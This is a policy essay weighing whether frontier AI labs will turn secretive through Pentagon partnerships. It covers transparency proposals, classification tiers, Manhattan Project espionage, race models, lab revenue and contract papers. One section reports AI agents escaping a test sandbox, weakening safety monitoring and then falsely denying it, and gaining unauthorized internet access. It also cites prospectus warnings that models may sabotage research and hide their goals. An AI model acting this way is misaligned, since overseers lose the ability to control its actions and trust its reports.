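OpenAI has not published the final text of its contract with the Pentagon, although the text would clear the company if its account is right. It may be withholding the text out of deference to a customer, but companies seldom publish their contracts with anybody. Money can't explain much deference, because the sums are small for a frontier lab. Fear is a better explanation, given how the Pentagon had just treated Anthropic. Even so, a frightened lab has more reason to keep quiet about what the military does with its models than about the models themselves, because investors, recruits and business customers all want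 to hear about the models.

The lab and the government may also both prefer that nobody asks questions. The president Kokotajlo describes becomes "a fellow conspirator so to speak" without needing a contract or secrecy law. The Pentagon later added new items to the 2025 contracts and withheld the descriptions, citing both military secrecy and corporate confidentiality, so readers can't tell which partner the redactions protect.

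A common interest like this can end suddenly, as it did between Anthropic and the Pentagon, and presidents leave office. Secrets that depend on goodwill between executives and politicians seem likely to last months rather than years, though months may be enough if AI improves as fast as Kokotajlo expects.

### Could a company do it alone?

Most of Kokotajlo's argument holds even without government involvement. A company that fears backlash and competition has its own reasons to hide a breakthrough, and a small group will judge the safety of a secret model whether or not the group includes officials. Labs already keep secrets from the government. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, complains that the world's most capable models are undisclosed and available only to AI companies' staff, which leaves a gap in the government's testing.

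They might prefer to go on doing so. Commenting on a copy of *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* on the forum LessWrong, one reader predicted that a president who understood what a company had built would take control of it, by threats or by subtler means. An executive who expected that would not go to the White House for protection, so the president's involvement is the least certain step in Kokotajlo's argument.

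A simple calculation with invented numbers suggests that using AI to shrink the research team could protect a secret better than the White House can. Suppose each person who knows a secret has the same chance *q* of leaking it in any month, independently of the others. The chance that *n* people keep it for *t* months is then (1 − *q*) to the power *nt*. If *q* is 0.1%, a secret that 2,000 people know will almost certainly leak within six months, but 50 people have a 74% chance of keeping it that long. Telling 100 officials as well would lower this to about 41%, unless the threat of prison cut everyone's chance of leaking by two-thirds, which would bring it back to 74%.

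The arithmetic leaves out what happens after a leak, which is the best reason to think that partnership adds to the secrecy companies can manage alone. Another reader of the essay thought it likely that people in the industry and investors basically know what is happening, but that everyone else can dismiss it as hype unless a more credible source confirms it. A president who already knew the secret could deny the story, whereas one who first learned of it from the leak might order an investigation.

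### What Kokotajlo would have companies publish

Kokotajlo says he is not confident in his argument, and is less confident in his remedies. He wants the public to know what the best systems can do without releasing the model weights, the numbers that anyone would need to copy a model. Chief executives would first promise not to train AGI in secret. Company commitments and government rules would then make the promise hard to break:

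- Once its models reached a set score on certain tests, a company would publish the best results of its internal models.
- At least 10,000 outside researchers would get closely monitored access to every model the company was still using internally.
- The company would publish a safety case, a reasoned argument that its AI is not endangering the public, and keep it up to date. Employees could criticize it in public without asking permission.

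He estimates that this would put 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower into checking the models and the arguments for their safety. The labs' recent arrangements with METR and a few similar organizations are a tiny step in this direction. Kokotajlo has since become more ambitious. He and many co-authors wrote "AI 2040", a plan for delaying superintelligence in which the United States and China both become extremely open about their AI research. He discussed the plan on a Lawfare podcast. Dean Ball, who wrote a separate set of transparency proposals with Kokotajlo, has joined OpenAI to work on policy, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*.

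Kokotajlo admits that the same few executives and officials would still make the decisions. The LessWrong reader who expected the president to take over doubted that openness would spread power at all. This reader argued that whoever sets the AI's goals has the power, and that nobody has a reliable way to let humanity as a whole set them. That is a good objection to the hope that publicity would make the process democratic. Publicity could still deter abuse, since courts, legislators and voters can act only against a danger they know about.

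Kokotajlo used to oppose openness because he thought it would fuel a race. He now thinks that companies are already racing about as hard as they can, and that China will learn the secrets whether or not the American public does. One reader replied that American companies probably don't spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project. Published scores would show competitors which lines of research pay off and help them raise money, and access to the models would let them train their own on the answers. The same reader worried that outside researchers would misuse the models, but was persuaded after others proposed close monitoring, and suggested having people audit about one transcript in a thousand. The readers did not settle how much the disclosures would speed up competitors.

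## The case that the most capable AI needs more secrecy

Kokotajlo thinks AI will soon be so powerful that companies must tell the public what their best models can do. Others also expect AI to become that powerful soon but draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that foreign spies will try hard to get the models, so the government should help the labs keep their secrets, even if that makes the labs somewhat less open.

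### What a spy would want

The most valuable thing to steal from a frontier lab is the weights of its best model. A thief who copies them gets the model without paying for the research or computing, and can strip out its safeguards. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the United States has a decisive lead in computing, which makes unreleased weights especially attractive to countries with fewer chips. A lab's methods are also worth stealing, and they are harder to guard because an engineer can explain a new training method in conversation. Weights are a very large file, so a lab can limit who handles it and watch for anyone moving it.

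Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist who wrote a book on the failures of America's open-government laws, is an unlikely advocate of secrecy. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, Arnold (2025) calls the labs' security "swiss cheese", relying on a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI. The report described attacks costing less than $20,000 that could paralyze a data center, Chinese components that could give spies a back door, and a way to work out a small model's design from the electricity its hardware uses.

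Some of this evidence of theft is weaker than it sounds. Paralyzing a data center is sabotage, not theft, and working out the design of a small model is very different from copying the weights of a large one. Still, the 2023 hack of OpenAI shows that real intruders do get into AI labs.

Companies probably can't fix this by themselves. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) cites a scale of security levels for AI systems set out by researchers at RAND, a think tank. The highest, Security Level 5, is for defense against the most capable states, and the researchers doubted that a company could reach it "without significant government assistance". Governments can investigate employees' backgrounds and run counterintelligence operations in several countries at once. They also have more reason to pay for security, because if a rival power steals a model, the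 company loses some business but the country may lose a military advantage. The company will therefore tend to spend less on security than its government would like.

Arnold adds that secure data centers take years to build, while models improve in months. A government that waits for proof that a model is dangerous will be too late to protect it.

### Arnold's three tiers

Arnold would match the secrecy to the danger. Low-risk models would stay unregulated, with perhaps just enough disclosure for civil society groups to monitor them. Companies would have to test intermediate-risk models for safety and be open about them, but the state would enforce secrecy for the most sensitive assets, such as weights and new algorithms. For high-risk models, he wants government-audited data centers, staff with federal clearances, and a new classification system that makes both the models and the methods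 for building them state secrets. Officials would assign each model to a tier based on how well it plans, how independently it makes decisions, whether it keeps its goals when people try to change them, and whether it has military uses.

The top tier would greatly change the law by treating some commercial models roughly as the Atomic Energy Act treats bomb designs.

How much the public could learn about a model would depend on which tier officials put it in. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic held back from general release, looks like a candidate for the top tier. If officials had put it there, much of its system card might have been a state secret, including the parts about how the model misbehaved. In the middle tier, Anthropic could have published the card much as it did, with stricter rules only for the weights and perhaps the algorithms. Arnold doesn't say what the public would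 learn about a high-risk model.

Arnold explains why disclosure isn't enough. Amodei had proposed in 2025 that the law require labs to publish their safety tests and their plans for reducing risks. Arnold thought this a reasonable compromise for the time but pointed out that it wouldn't stop spies. That is true, but better security wouldn't show anyone whether the model was safe.

### A partnership or a single project

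Zelikow and colleagues, who include the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, wanted the government to work with private labs rather than replace them. They thought public institutions had no prospect of matching the companies' money, staff and knowledge. The government would focus on what hostile states might do with AI, partly by having models built to do harm so it could study them. Companies might set up separate subsidiaries for this work, similar to secured enclaves.

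Under this design, officials would learn far more about the labs than they do now. The Defense Production Act already gives the president broad power to demand information from companies. The public would learn less, but still something, because government evaluators would have to explain their judgments in terms ordinary citizens could understand. The proposal warned against relying on nationalization or "blunt coercion". It also called for civilian agencies to lead and allied countries to be involved, partly because the labs' best researchers come from all over the world and would need to believe the work made more than one country safer. Fourteen months later, Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to take Claude from Anthropic.

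In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast something closer to a government takeover. He expected some kind of government AGI project to exist by 2027 or 2028 and a few hundred core researchers to move to a secure location. He argued that no startup could handle superintelligence. He also argued that secrecy would help safety, because a country with a comfortable lead could use some of it to make its AI safe, but theft could wipe out that lead overnight. Later that year the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first. As far as the public knows, no such project had begun by December 2026, though Aschenbrenner's forecast still had time to come true. The government had mostly bought access to the labs' models and argued about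 the terms.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes seven features to make a government AGI project less dangerous, but takes no position on whether such a project would be a good idea. Technical staff would have to report on their models at regular intervals, after each large increase in computing, and whenever a model showed an ability on an agreed list. For emergencies, the paper suggests copying CRITIC, a system for urgent intelligence warnings that the government set up in 1959. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time that critical news took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

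A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, would have to approve the training of new models. Both staff and leaders could call an emergency halt, and auditors would check the people who manage the risks. The board would also set limits on how much of the research AI could do by itself. One team would track foreign progress and prepare for diplomatic crises, while another would develop ways to verify an international agreement to limit AI.

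Almost all of this information would go to people inside the project or the executive branch. Foreign governments might learn something from the verification work, but the public would have to rely on whistleblowers. Hastings-Woodhouse wants stronger legal protection for them. Outsiders could also lose their usual point of comparison, which is commercial models of similar strength that they can test. She notes that the Defense Production Act might let the government claim so many chips that nobody else could train a frontier model, though lawyers dispute this.

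### What the Manhattan Project hid, and from whom

All these proposals assume that secrecy works against the rivals it targets. The usual example is the atomic bomb project, where secrecy had a mixed record.

The Manhattan Project took secrecy very seriously. It generated more than 1,500 leak investigations, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”*. The National Counterintelligence Center's official history, *Security and the Manhattan Project*, describes security agents who posed as hotel clerks, electricians and gamblers. They caught Soviet sources at laboratories in Berkeley and Chicago, but learned only after the war about the spying at Los Alamos, where scientists were designing the bomb. Aftergood (2014), in *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*, cites a then newly declassified page of the project's internal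 history, which in 1944 recorded officials' belief that they had stopped any substantial leak to foreign spies.

The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Espionage* (2014) describes what spies gave the Soviet Union. Theodore Hall, a physicist just out of Harvard, passed on the basic science of the implosion bomb and a report on the scientists at Los Alamos. Klaus Fuchs, who calculated how powerful the explosion would be, gave detailed information about the design. David Greenglass, a machinist, provided a crude sketch and twelve pages of notes. George Koval, a trained Soviet agent with a top-secret clearance, reported on the Oak Ridge plants and on the device that started the chain reaction. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on August 29, 1949. According to Atomic Archive's *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*, it was a near copy of Fat Man, the American plutonium bomb, based on Fuchs's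 descriptions.

At the end of 1942 Vannevar Bush, who directed wartime research, told President Roosevelt that defending the atomic bomb project's budget before an appropriations committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy". Wellerstein (2011), in *Origins of the Nuclear Black Budget*, explains that Bush feared leaks and doubted that any committee would believe in an atomic bomb. In 1944 Congress approved $800 million for the project under the heading "expediting production". Catie Edmondson, a *New York Times* reporter who investigated the episode, says in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project* that only seven or eight legislators knew what the money was for.

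Other members of Congress could see that something was going on. Patterson (1945), the under secretary of war, reported in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* that the project employed 120,000 people and that members of Congress were hearing rumors of waste from constituents. He had told a House subcommittee that the project had spent $1.2 billion, but declined to answer several other questions. The War Department had also turned away a Senate committee under Harry Truman that wanted to visit the site in Washington State. When Albert Engel, a congressman from Michigan, threatened to demand an investigation, Patterson recommended showing him a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads, which Patterson thought would satisfy him for the time being. So legislators could learn the project's size but not its purpose, and Truman got a proper explanation only after he became president.

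Kokotajlo takes the history of the Manhattan Project as a warning. He wrote for the AI Futures Project that, despite the project's secrecy, Stalin knew more about it than Congress did. This is part of the reason he stopped opposing openness, since he expects Chinese spies to be as successful as the Soviet ones were. If he is right, secrecy mostly keeps information from the American public.

The same history can also support the security case. The spies stole designs, which are closer to a lab's weights and methods than to its test scores. The designs saved the Soviet Union time and money, so better protection at Los Alamos would have been very valuable. Project leaders found no evidence of German spying during the war, so secrecy may well have worked against the enemy they feared most. Bush also had reason to worry about Congress. Wellerstein notes that Truman, as a senator, had some idea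 of the project's goal and leaked it to a constituent.

But Arnold's clearances probably would not have stopped these people. Koval had a clearance, and Fuchs arrived with an allied delegation, so the allied partnership that Zelikow and colleagues recommend would have the same weakness. Hall later said he had feared an American monopoly on nuclear weapons. An AI researcher could easily come to have the same fear about superintelligence, and a background check is unlikely to detect a fear that develops afterward.

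Secrecy also hurt the project itself. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, divided the work so that each scientist knew as little as possible about the rest. The physicist Leo Szilard told Congress after the war that this had delayed the bomb by 18 months because nobody "put two and two together". Szilard was a leading critic of the policy, so the figure may be too high, but others also complained. Edward Condon left Los Alamos after a month, partly because he found the restrictions so depressing. Groves put finishing the bomb ahead of strict security. When a counterintelligence officer reported that Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, might still have ties to the Communist Party, Groves ordered that he be cleared anyway because he considered him essential. A lab that lost many of its foreign researchers to clearance rules would also have to choose between strict security and keeping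 people it needs.

### How knowing a rival's progress can raise the risk

A formal model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) supports Kokotajlo's earlier view that openness makes races worse. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams.

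Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1, meaning each thinks losing is as bad as a disaster. On a capability scale from 0 to 2, team A is at 1.2 and team B is at 1.0.

If neither team knows either number, both choose complete safety. A team that cut its safety to 0.9 would raise its chance of winning from 50% to about 55%. But its AI would cause a disaster one time in ten, so its overall chance of building a successful AI would fall to about 49%.

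Now suppose both teams can see both numbers. With complete safety, A scores 0.2 and B scores 0, so B is certain to lose. B would do better to cut its safety to 0.79, which would put it just ahead of A with a 79% chance of success. A would have to respond by cutting its own safety, then B would cut again, and so on until A's safety had fallen to 0.2. A would then score 1.0, which B can't beat even by taking no precautions. A would win the race and have an 80% chance of causing a disaster.

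If each team knows only its own capability, the risk for this pair is in between. The last column of the table gives the average over all capabilities the two teams might have, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| What each team knows | A's safety level | Risk of disaster for this pair | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither team's capability | 1.0 | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 0.6 | 40% | 33% |
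| Both teams' capabilities | 0.2 | 80% | 42% |

The zero in the first row applies only if teams don't even know their own strength. The paper presented this as a fair description of AI research in 2013, when nobody knew how hard the problem was. That description doesn't fit a lab that tests its models every week, so the realistic comparison today is between 33% and 42%.

Even that difference depends on the other assumptions. Halving the enmity to 0.5 lowers the two figures to 19% and 23%. If capability also matters much less than corner-cutting, so that it ranges only from 0 to 0.5, the order reverses, and the risk is 78% when teams know only their own capability and 67% when they know both. Knowing both capabilities can also make the race safer in the original example. If A were ahead by 1 or more, B would have no hope of catching up and A would take every precaution. *Uncertainty, Information,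 and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds the same two opposing effects in a later model of competition between states.

Most importantly, Armstrong and colleagues' model leaves out the possibility that the teams make a deal. They acknowledge in a footnote that secrecy can make it harder for rivals to build trust and reach an agreement. A newer model by Fudenberg and Koh addresses this by letting two companies choose how fast to advance toward a danger threshold. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which summarizes their results, reports that companies find it harder to keep to a slower pace when they can hide their capabilities. Secrecy may therefore reduce the danger if a race is unavoidable, but it also makes it harder for rivals to agree to slow down.

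The model is also about what rivals know, and it leaves out the voters, journalists and outside scientists who might notice a mistake. If Chinese intelligence already knows how capable American models are, publishing the scores gives China little new information and gives the public a lot. Publication could intensify the race if China doesn't already know.

### Guarding the weights without hiding the capabilities

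Both sides would publish some things and keep others secret. Kokotajlo would still keep the weights from terrorists, and he accepts that his proposals would let some bad actors learn things sooner. Arnold says he values transparency deeply, and his middle tier would require openness but keep the weights secret. Zelikow and colleagues would keep frontier weights private unless independent evaluators had examined the risks, but they want those evaluators to make their conclusions public.

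A company could keep its models' weights secret and still publish test results and its argument that the models are safe. Anthropic did something like this when it published the Mythos Preview system card without releasing the model.

Publishing results can still spur on competitors. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) analyzes developers' public warnings about dangerous capabilities. Such a warning makes a competitor more cautious by confirming the danger, but it also reveals that the developer is probably ahead, which makes catching up more valuable. The paper cites Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April, soon after which OpenAI expanded its own restricted-access cybersecurity program. That may be a coincidence, because OpenAI had been running the program since February. In the paper's model, each public warning gives competitors less incentive to catch up if developers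 can also report some hazards confidentially.

The main remaining disagreement is about methods. Kokotajlo thinks the arguments in a safety case would not help China race faster. That is probably true of some, such as the results of a test for deception. But a convincing safety case may have to explain how the company trained the model, and in Arnold's top tier that explanation would be a state secret.

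## The case that the labs stay visible

Kokotajlo and Arnold disagree about whether secrecy would be good, but both take seriously the idea that a frontier lab could become mostly secret. A third view is that this is unlikely for a company that earns its money by selling models. On this view, defense work is a small, separate part of the business, and the rest has to stay public to attract customers, researchers and investors.

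### A small customer with a long reach

Anthropic had to disclose figures for its defense business in March 2026, when it asked the courts to lift the Pentagon's blacklisting. Its executives told the judge they expected more than $500 million in annual revenue from public-sector customers in 2026, according to *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*, a Reuters report in The Standard. They valued existing and expected Pentagon contracts at more than $150 million a year.

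By the third quarter, Anthropic was taking in $16.8 billion every three months, according to Mowshowitz. At that rate, the Pentagon's $150 million would be about a fifth of one percent of its revenue, and all public-sector sales would be less than one percent. Both percentages were higher in March, when the company was smaller, and its executives expected public-sector sales to reach billions of dollars within five years. For now, private business brings in far more revenue. PitchBook (2026), an investment research firm, estimated in June that business customers accounted for about 80% of Anthropic's revenue. OpenAI and Google haven't published a comparable figure for defense. Google's 2025 Pentagon contract is capped at $200 million, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, took in about $350 billion in 2024.

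Consumers sometimes object to defense work. Quartz reports that people uninstalled ChatGPT almost four times as often on the day after OpenAI announced its Pentagon deal as on the day before, and that downloads of Claude rose 51% that weekend. The one-day jump in uninstalls may have been a brief protest, but it gives labs some reason to keep military work separate from their consumer brands.

The Pentagon can hurt a lab much more than its spending suggests. Anthropic's chief financial officer told the court that the blacklisting could cost the company "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026, mostly by frightening other customers. More than 100 businesses had asked about the consequences of associating with Anthropic, and talks with financial institutions worth about $180 million had run into trouble. Anthropic had an obvious interest in making the harm look large, and its revenue kept growing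 quickly afterward. Still, a lab that worries about losing commercial customers has a reason to avoid angering the Pentagon, even if it doesn't need the contract.

### The need to keep releasing models

According to *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026), more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models that are at most six months old. A lab that kept its new models to itself for half a year would therefore be selling products that most of its customers had already left or wanted to leave. Mowshowitz thinks competition hurt Anthropic in the third quarter, when customers disliked some of its models and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra, though its revenue still grew 45% in those three months.

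Customers can leave at any time, as Kahn points out, and the company's computing bills won't shrink if they do. By Mowshowitz's count, its computing commitments are about six times the $131 billion it had on hand before it sold shares to the public. It could survive a quiet year, but it can't pay for its plans without selling a lot of AI.

The need to recruit researchers also gives labs a reason to avoid secrecy. The government gives security clearances almost exclusively to US citizens, so a lab that classified its main research would have to exclude many of its researchers. Those who stayed would find it harder to show other employers what they had done.

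All this gives a lab strong reasons to release good models, but it could still keep its best one for its own research. Anthropic says in its prospectus that it will lose to rivals if it fails to get AI to improve AI.

The government can also take a released model off the market. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and the company disabled them for all customers to be sure of complying. It restored them after the government lifted the restrictions, but warned investors that the same thing could happen again, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) treated the episode as a danger to the company's share sale. Researchers testing the models lost access along with everyone else, but they knew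 about the withdrawal because a company can't discreetly withdraw a popular product.

### What OpenAI's principles promise

OpenAI published its National Security Principles on July 8, 2026, after consulting employees and David Kris, a former head of the Justice Department's national security division. It will not support three kinds of use:

- mass domestic surveillance;
- high-stakes decisions, including decisions to use force, without appropriate human judgment and accountability;
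- uses that evade the law or oversight.

OpenAI does not rule out offensive military operations or intelligence work, and it allows some uses in targeting after closer scrutiny. OpenAI confirms in *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) that its principles cover its existing work for the Pentagon.

OpenAI's principles provide for oversight, but mainly by officials. The company wants high-risk deployments designed so that government overseers with the right authority and expertise can examine them, with audit logs and similar tools where the risk justifies it. It accepts that in some sensitive settings its own "visibility may appropriately be limited". It expects to build up "case law" as it decides which government projects to accept. It will share these precedents inside the company, as far as legal and security obligations allow, and announce any resulting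 changes to the principles. So outsiders would learn that a rule had changed, but probably not which project led to the change.

OpenAI took the same approach in August, when it offered government oversight bodies $5 million in training, technical support and credits. It plans to help them test tools for reconstructing how AI contributed to an official's decision. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026), only authorized officials will have access to the evidence and findings. Inspectors who now work through paper files might learn a great deal from such tools, but the public would have to trust the inspectors.

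OpenAI can also rewrite its principles at any time, as it rewrote its ban on military uses in 2024, and the Pentagon never signed them. Some of the wording is loose. OpenAI opposes "unauthorized or unconstrained" domestic monitoring, which may leave room for monitoring that an agency has authorized. Its demand for "appropriate human judgment" over the use of force closely resembles the Pentagon's own directive on autonomous weapons, so it may add no new restriction.

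OpenAI says that its Pentagon contract contains similar limits, which would be harder to change. On March 2 it reported adding a ban on domestic surveillance using personal data bought from companies. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) also says that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a new agreement to use its services. The public might not hear of such an agreement.

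The other labs have published less of this kind. After the Pentagon cut it off, Anthropic offered to keep supplying its models at "nominal cost" during the changeover, and said it had much more in common with the department than differences. Its dispute with the department was over two uses of its models, not the secrecy of military work. Google's AI principles, revised in February 2025, contain no list of forbidden uses. In them, Google promises human oversight and respect for "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights", but a reader could hardly predict from this what Google would refuse.

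### Bad news the labs published anyway

OpenAI published a surprising amount of embarrassing information about its own research in 2026, while the Pentagon was running its models on classified networks. On July 21 it disclosed that several of its models had worked together to escape an isolated test environment through a previously unknown security flaw. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns against OpenAI's corporate restructuring, uses this disclosure to criticize the company. By October 16 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). A few days later it described two more cases, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring and one of them had then falsely denied doing so.

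OpenAI also explained that it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. *Managing frontier AI risk* describes what the company changed before resuming, including a central system that can halt a job's model output within 35 seconds. Few outsiders could have discovered the pause on their own, since the company's products kept working.

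On December 4, Anthropic published measurements of its models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). OpenAI's leaders had proposed that labs agree on limits to AI's abilities and measure those abilities by perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan released the figures and argued that perplexity is easy to game and misses much of what makes a model capable. Competitors and the public got new data about Anthropic's progress during the policy dispute.

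These disclosures are good evidence that a lab can hold classified contracts and still talk about its research, including what went wrong, but weaker evidence that it will keep doing so. Both companies were campaigning for the industry to slow down together, so accounts of dangerous behavior helped their case. State and European disclosure laws may also have prompted some of the reports.

The reports often came late. Most of the 19 cases dated from May or June. In one, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health data portal in June, but the government didn't learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI might never learn of misbehavior on an air-gapped military network.

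### What selling shares forces into the open

A company that sells shares to the public can't be so selective about what it discloses. Anthropic (2026) reports that it closed its initial public offering on November 20 after selling 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, which comes to about $93.5 billion. The total was already a record $81.3 billion before the banks took up their option on extra shares, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). SpaceX had set the previous record of $75 billion in June. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, expects OpenAI to go public in 2027.

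Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it had to file before the sale, explains who controls the company as well as reporting its financial results. A firm owned by the seven co-founders gets 50.1% of the votes on most questions put to shareholders, while a trust of people with no financial stake can choose a majority of the board. These people would decide whether to accept a more secret kind of government work.

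About 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's S-1 describe risks, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic warns that its models write much of its code and do a growing part of its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could sabotage that work or the training of later models. It adds that models have become better at concealing their goals, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". Outsiders can learn something about internal deployment from these warnings, but not how many chips or staff are involved.

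Investors can sue over false or misleading statements in a prospectus, so a prospectus is more reliable than a blog post. But executives also want the shares to sell. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic tried to sound like an ordinary company and played down the danger of AI and its own willingness to make sacrifices for safety.

Even a private lab shows up in other companies' filings. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* uses these filings to piece together Anthropic's computing deals. According to SpaceX's prospectus, Anthropic pays it $1.25 billion a month for capacity at two groups of data centers, under a contract that either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. TeraWulf, a data center company, reported a 20-year lease of about 401 megawatts in Kentucky. The method has gaps. A reported $6.8 billion deal with CoreWeave appears in a press release but in none of CoreWeave's filings.

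A listed American lab must also publicly disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. The theft of model weights would surely qualify at a company whose main asset is its models. The attorney general can delay the disclosure for national security reasons, at first for 30 days and in extraordinary cases for up to 120, and the Securities and Exchange Commission can allow more time after that.

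### What a filing can leave out

Rule 171 under the Securities Act of 1933 forbids companies to put classified information in a prospectus, and Rule 0-6 under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 forbids it in their later reports. A company that omits information for this reason instead files a statement from the responsible agency confirming that the material is classified or that a decision on its classification is pending. Because only the government can classify information, a lab can't use these rules to hide its ordinary commercial research.

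Section 13(b)(3) of the 1934 act goes further by letting the head of an agency, acting on the president's authority, excuse a listed company from its normal duty to keep accurate books and proper accounting controls. This takes a written directive for a particular national security matter, which lapses after a year unless the agency renews it. The agency must send Congress's intelligence committees a yearly summary. The law doesn't require anyone to tell shareholders, though a directive would not permit the company to defraud them.

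A lab would seldom need either exception. Companies generally have to disclose only what is material, which roughly means important to a reasonable investor. A $150 million contract is unlikely to be material to a company with revenue of more than $60 billion a year. Anthropic told investors about its dispute with the Pentagon because the dispute threatened its other business. It is hard to imagine a lab going secret for the Pentagon's sake when the contracts are so small relative to its revenue, but their small size also means the lab can say almost nothing about its work for the Pentagon.

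### Lockheed Martin, Boeing and Microsoft

Lockheed Martin is a listed company that got 73% of its sales from the US government in 2024. In the second quarter of 2025 it reported a $950 million loss on one classified program in its aeronautics division, without telling investors what it was building. Lockheed's F-117 stealth aircraft first flew in 1981, but the Air Force did not acknowledge it until 1988. So a public company can hide a product's existence for years if the government is the only customer.

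Boeing is more like a frontier lab because it also has a large commercial business. It builds secret military aircraft, but it publishes how many airliners it delivers each month, and airlines and regulators examine those planes closely. Even so, Boeing employees misled the Federal Aviation Administration about flight control software on the 737 MAX, and two crashes killed 346 people. The software was not classified, yet Boeing's commercial sales and securities filings did not reveal a dangerous engineering decision. Outsiders also know little about AI labs' safety practices.

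Microsoft is probably the closest match. It runs cloud services for classified American data, but its financial reports combine them with much larger commercial businesses, so investors can't tell how much it earns from secret work or whether that work is growing. They still learn a lot about the company as a whole. Investors in Alphabet, Google's parent company, are in a similar position, and Alphabet doesn't separately report spending by its AI lab, Google DeepMind.

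The model an AI lab supplies to a classified network is usually its commercial model or a close variant of it, unlike Boeing's fighters, which are different machines from its airliners. Outsiders can therefore learn a good deal about the military's model by testing the version they can buy, as long as the lab doesn't start building the two separately.

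## Whether secrecy spreads from military use to model development

People who expect the labs to stay visible assume that a classified network hides only what the military does with a model. Those who fear state secrecy expect it to spread to the training of the next model too. Who is right depends on what information passes between military users and the lab's researchers. Contracts and court records show that the military and the labs planned to share a lot of information, but they contain much less evidence about whether this has changed how the labs build their models.

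### The contract papers

The fullest evidence is the more than 400 pages of contract papers that The Intercept obtained in its Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. They cover the four labs' 2025 Pentagon contracts and later amendments. Only one of these contracts, OpenAI's of February 27, 2026, covers use on classified networks. When The Intercept published its report in September, it was still waiting for the other companies' equivalents.

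In June 2025 OpenAI told the public that its Pentagon contract would improve administration, such as health care for service members, and support cyber defense. In the papers, all four companies agree to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The Pentagon's own announcement of OpenAI's award mentioned warfighting, so careful readers already knew the work went beyond administration. The contract's size would have been harder for them to establish, because HigherGov, a website that collects federal contract records, lists it at up to $1,999,999, a hundredth of the $200 million the Pentagon announced.

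The "information sharing" clause in all four agreements covers briefings in both directions, some of them classified. It also lets the Pentagon give the labs its plans for adopting AI and test questions drawn from its own work. The labs comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy, and Google was also to report on how America's adversaries use AI. Engineers and policy experts from all four companies join officials in tabletop exercises that simulate real crises.

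The Pentagon wanted the labs' risk forecasts as an early warning about new models, to "avoid strategic surprise". In June 2025, OpenAI similarly promised federal, state and local governments insight into its upcoming models, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI just signed a huge deal with the US government*. Officials may therefore hear about a model well before the public does. But the public doesn't lose any information it used to get, because a lab that briefs the Pentagon on its own research can still publish the same facts.

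One stated purpose of this sharing is the "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for problems in intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. No other phrase in the released papers ties military use so directly to model development. The phrase could refer to the models everyone buys, or only to the military prototypes. Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military AI at Cambridge, told The Intercept that the papers show engineers "working in lockstep" with the Pentagon on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. The papers do show that the companies agreed to work closely with the Pentagon. The list of deliverables would show what the engineers built, but the government blacked out the descriptions of the deliverables it added later.

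In the February 27 contract, OpenAI agreed to embed its engineers with the military, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations. The redacted "System Oversight" section could let OpenAI inspect how the military uses its models, or let the Pentagon inspect OpenAI. The papers from Google and xAI contain no such section, but their classified contracts are missing and could contain one.

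### What a lab sees after it hands over a model

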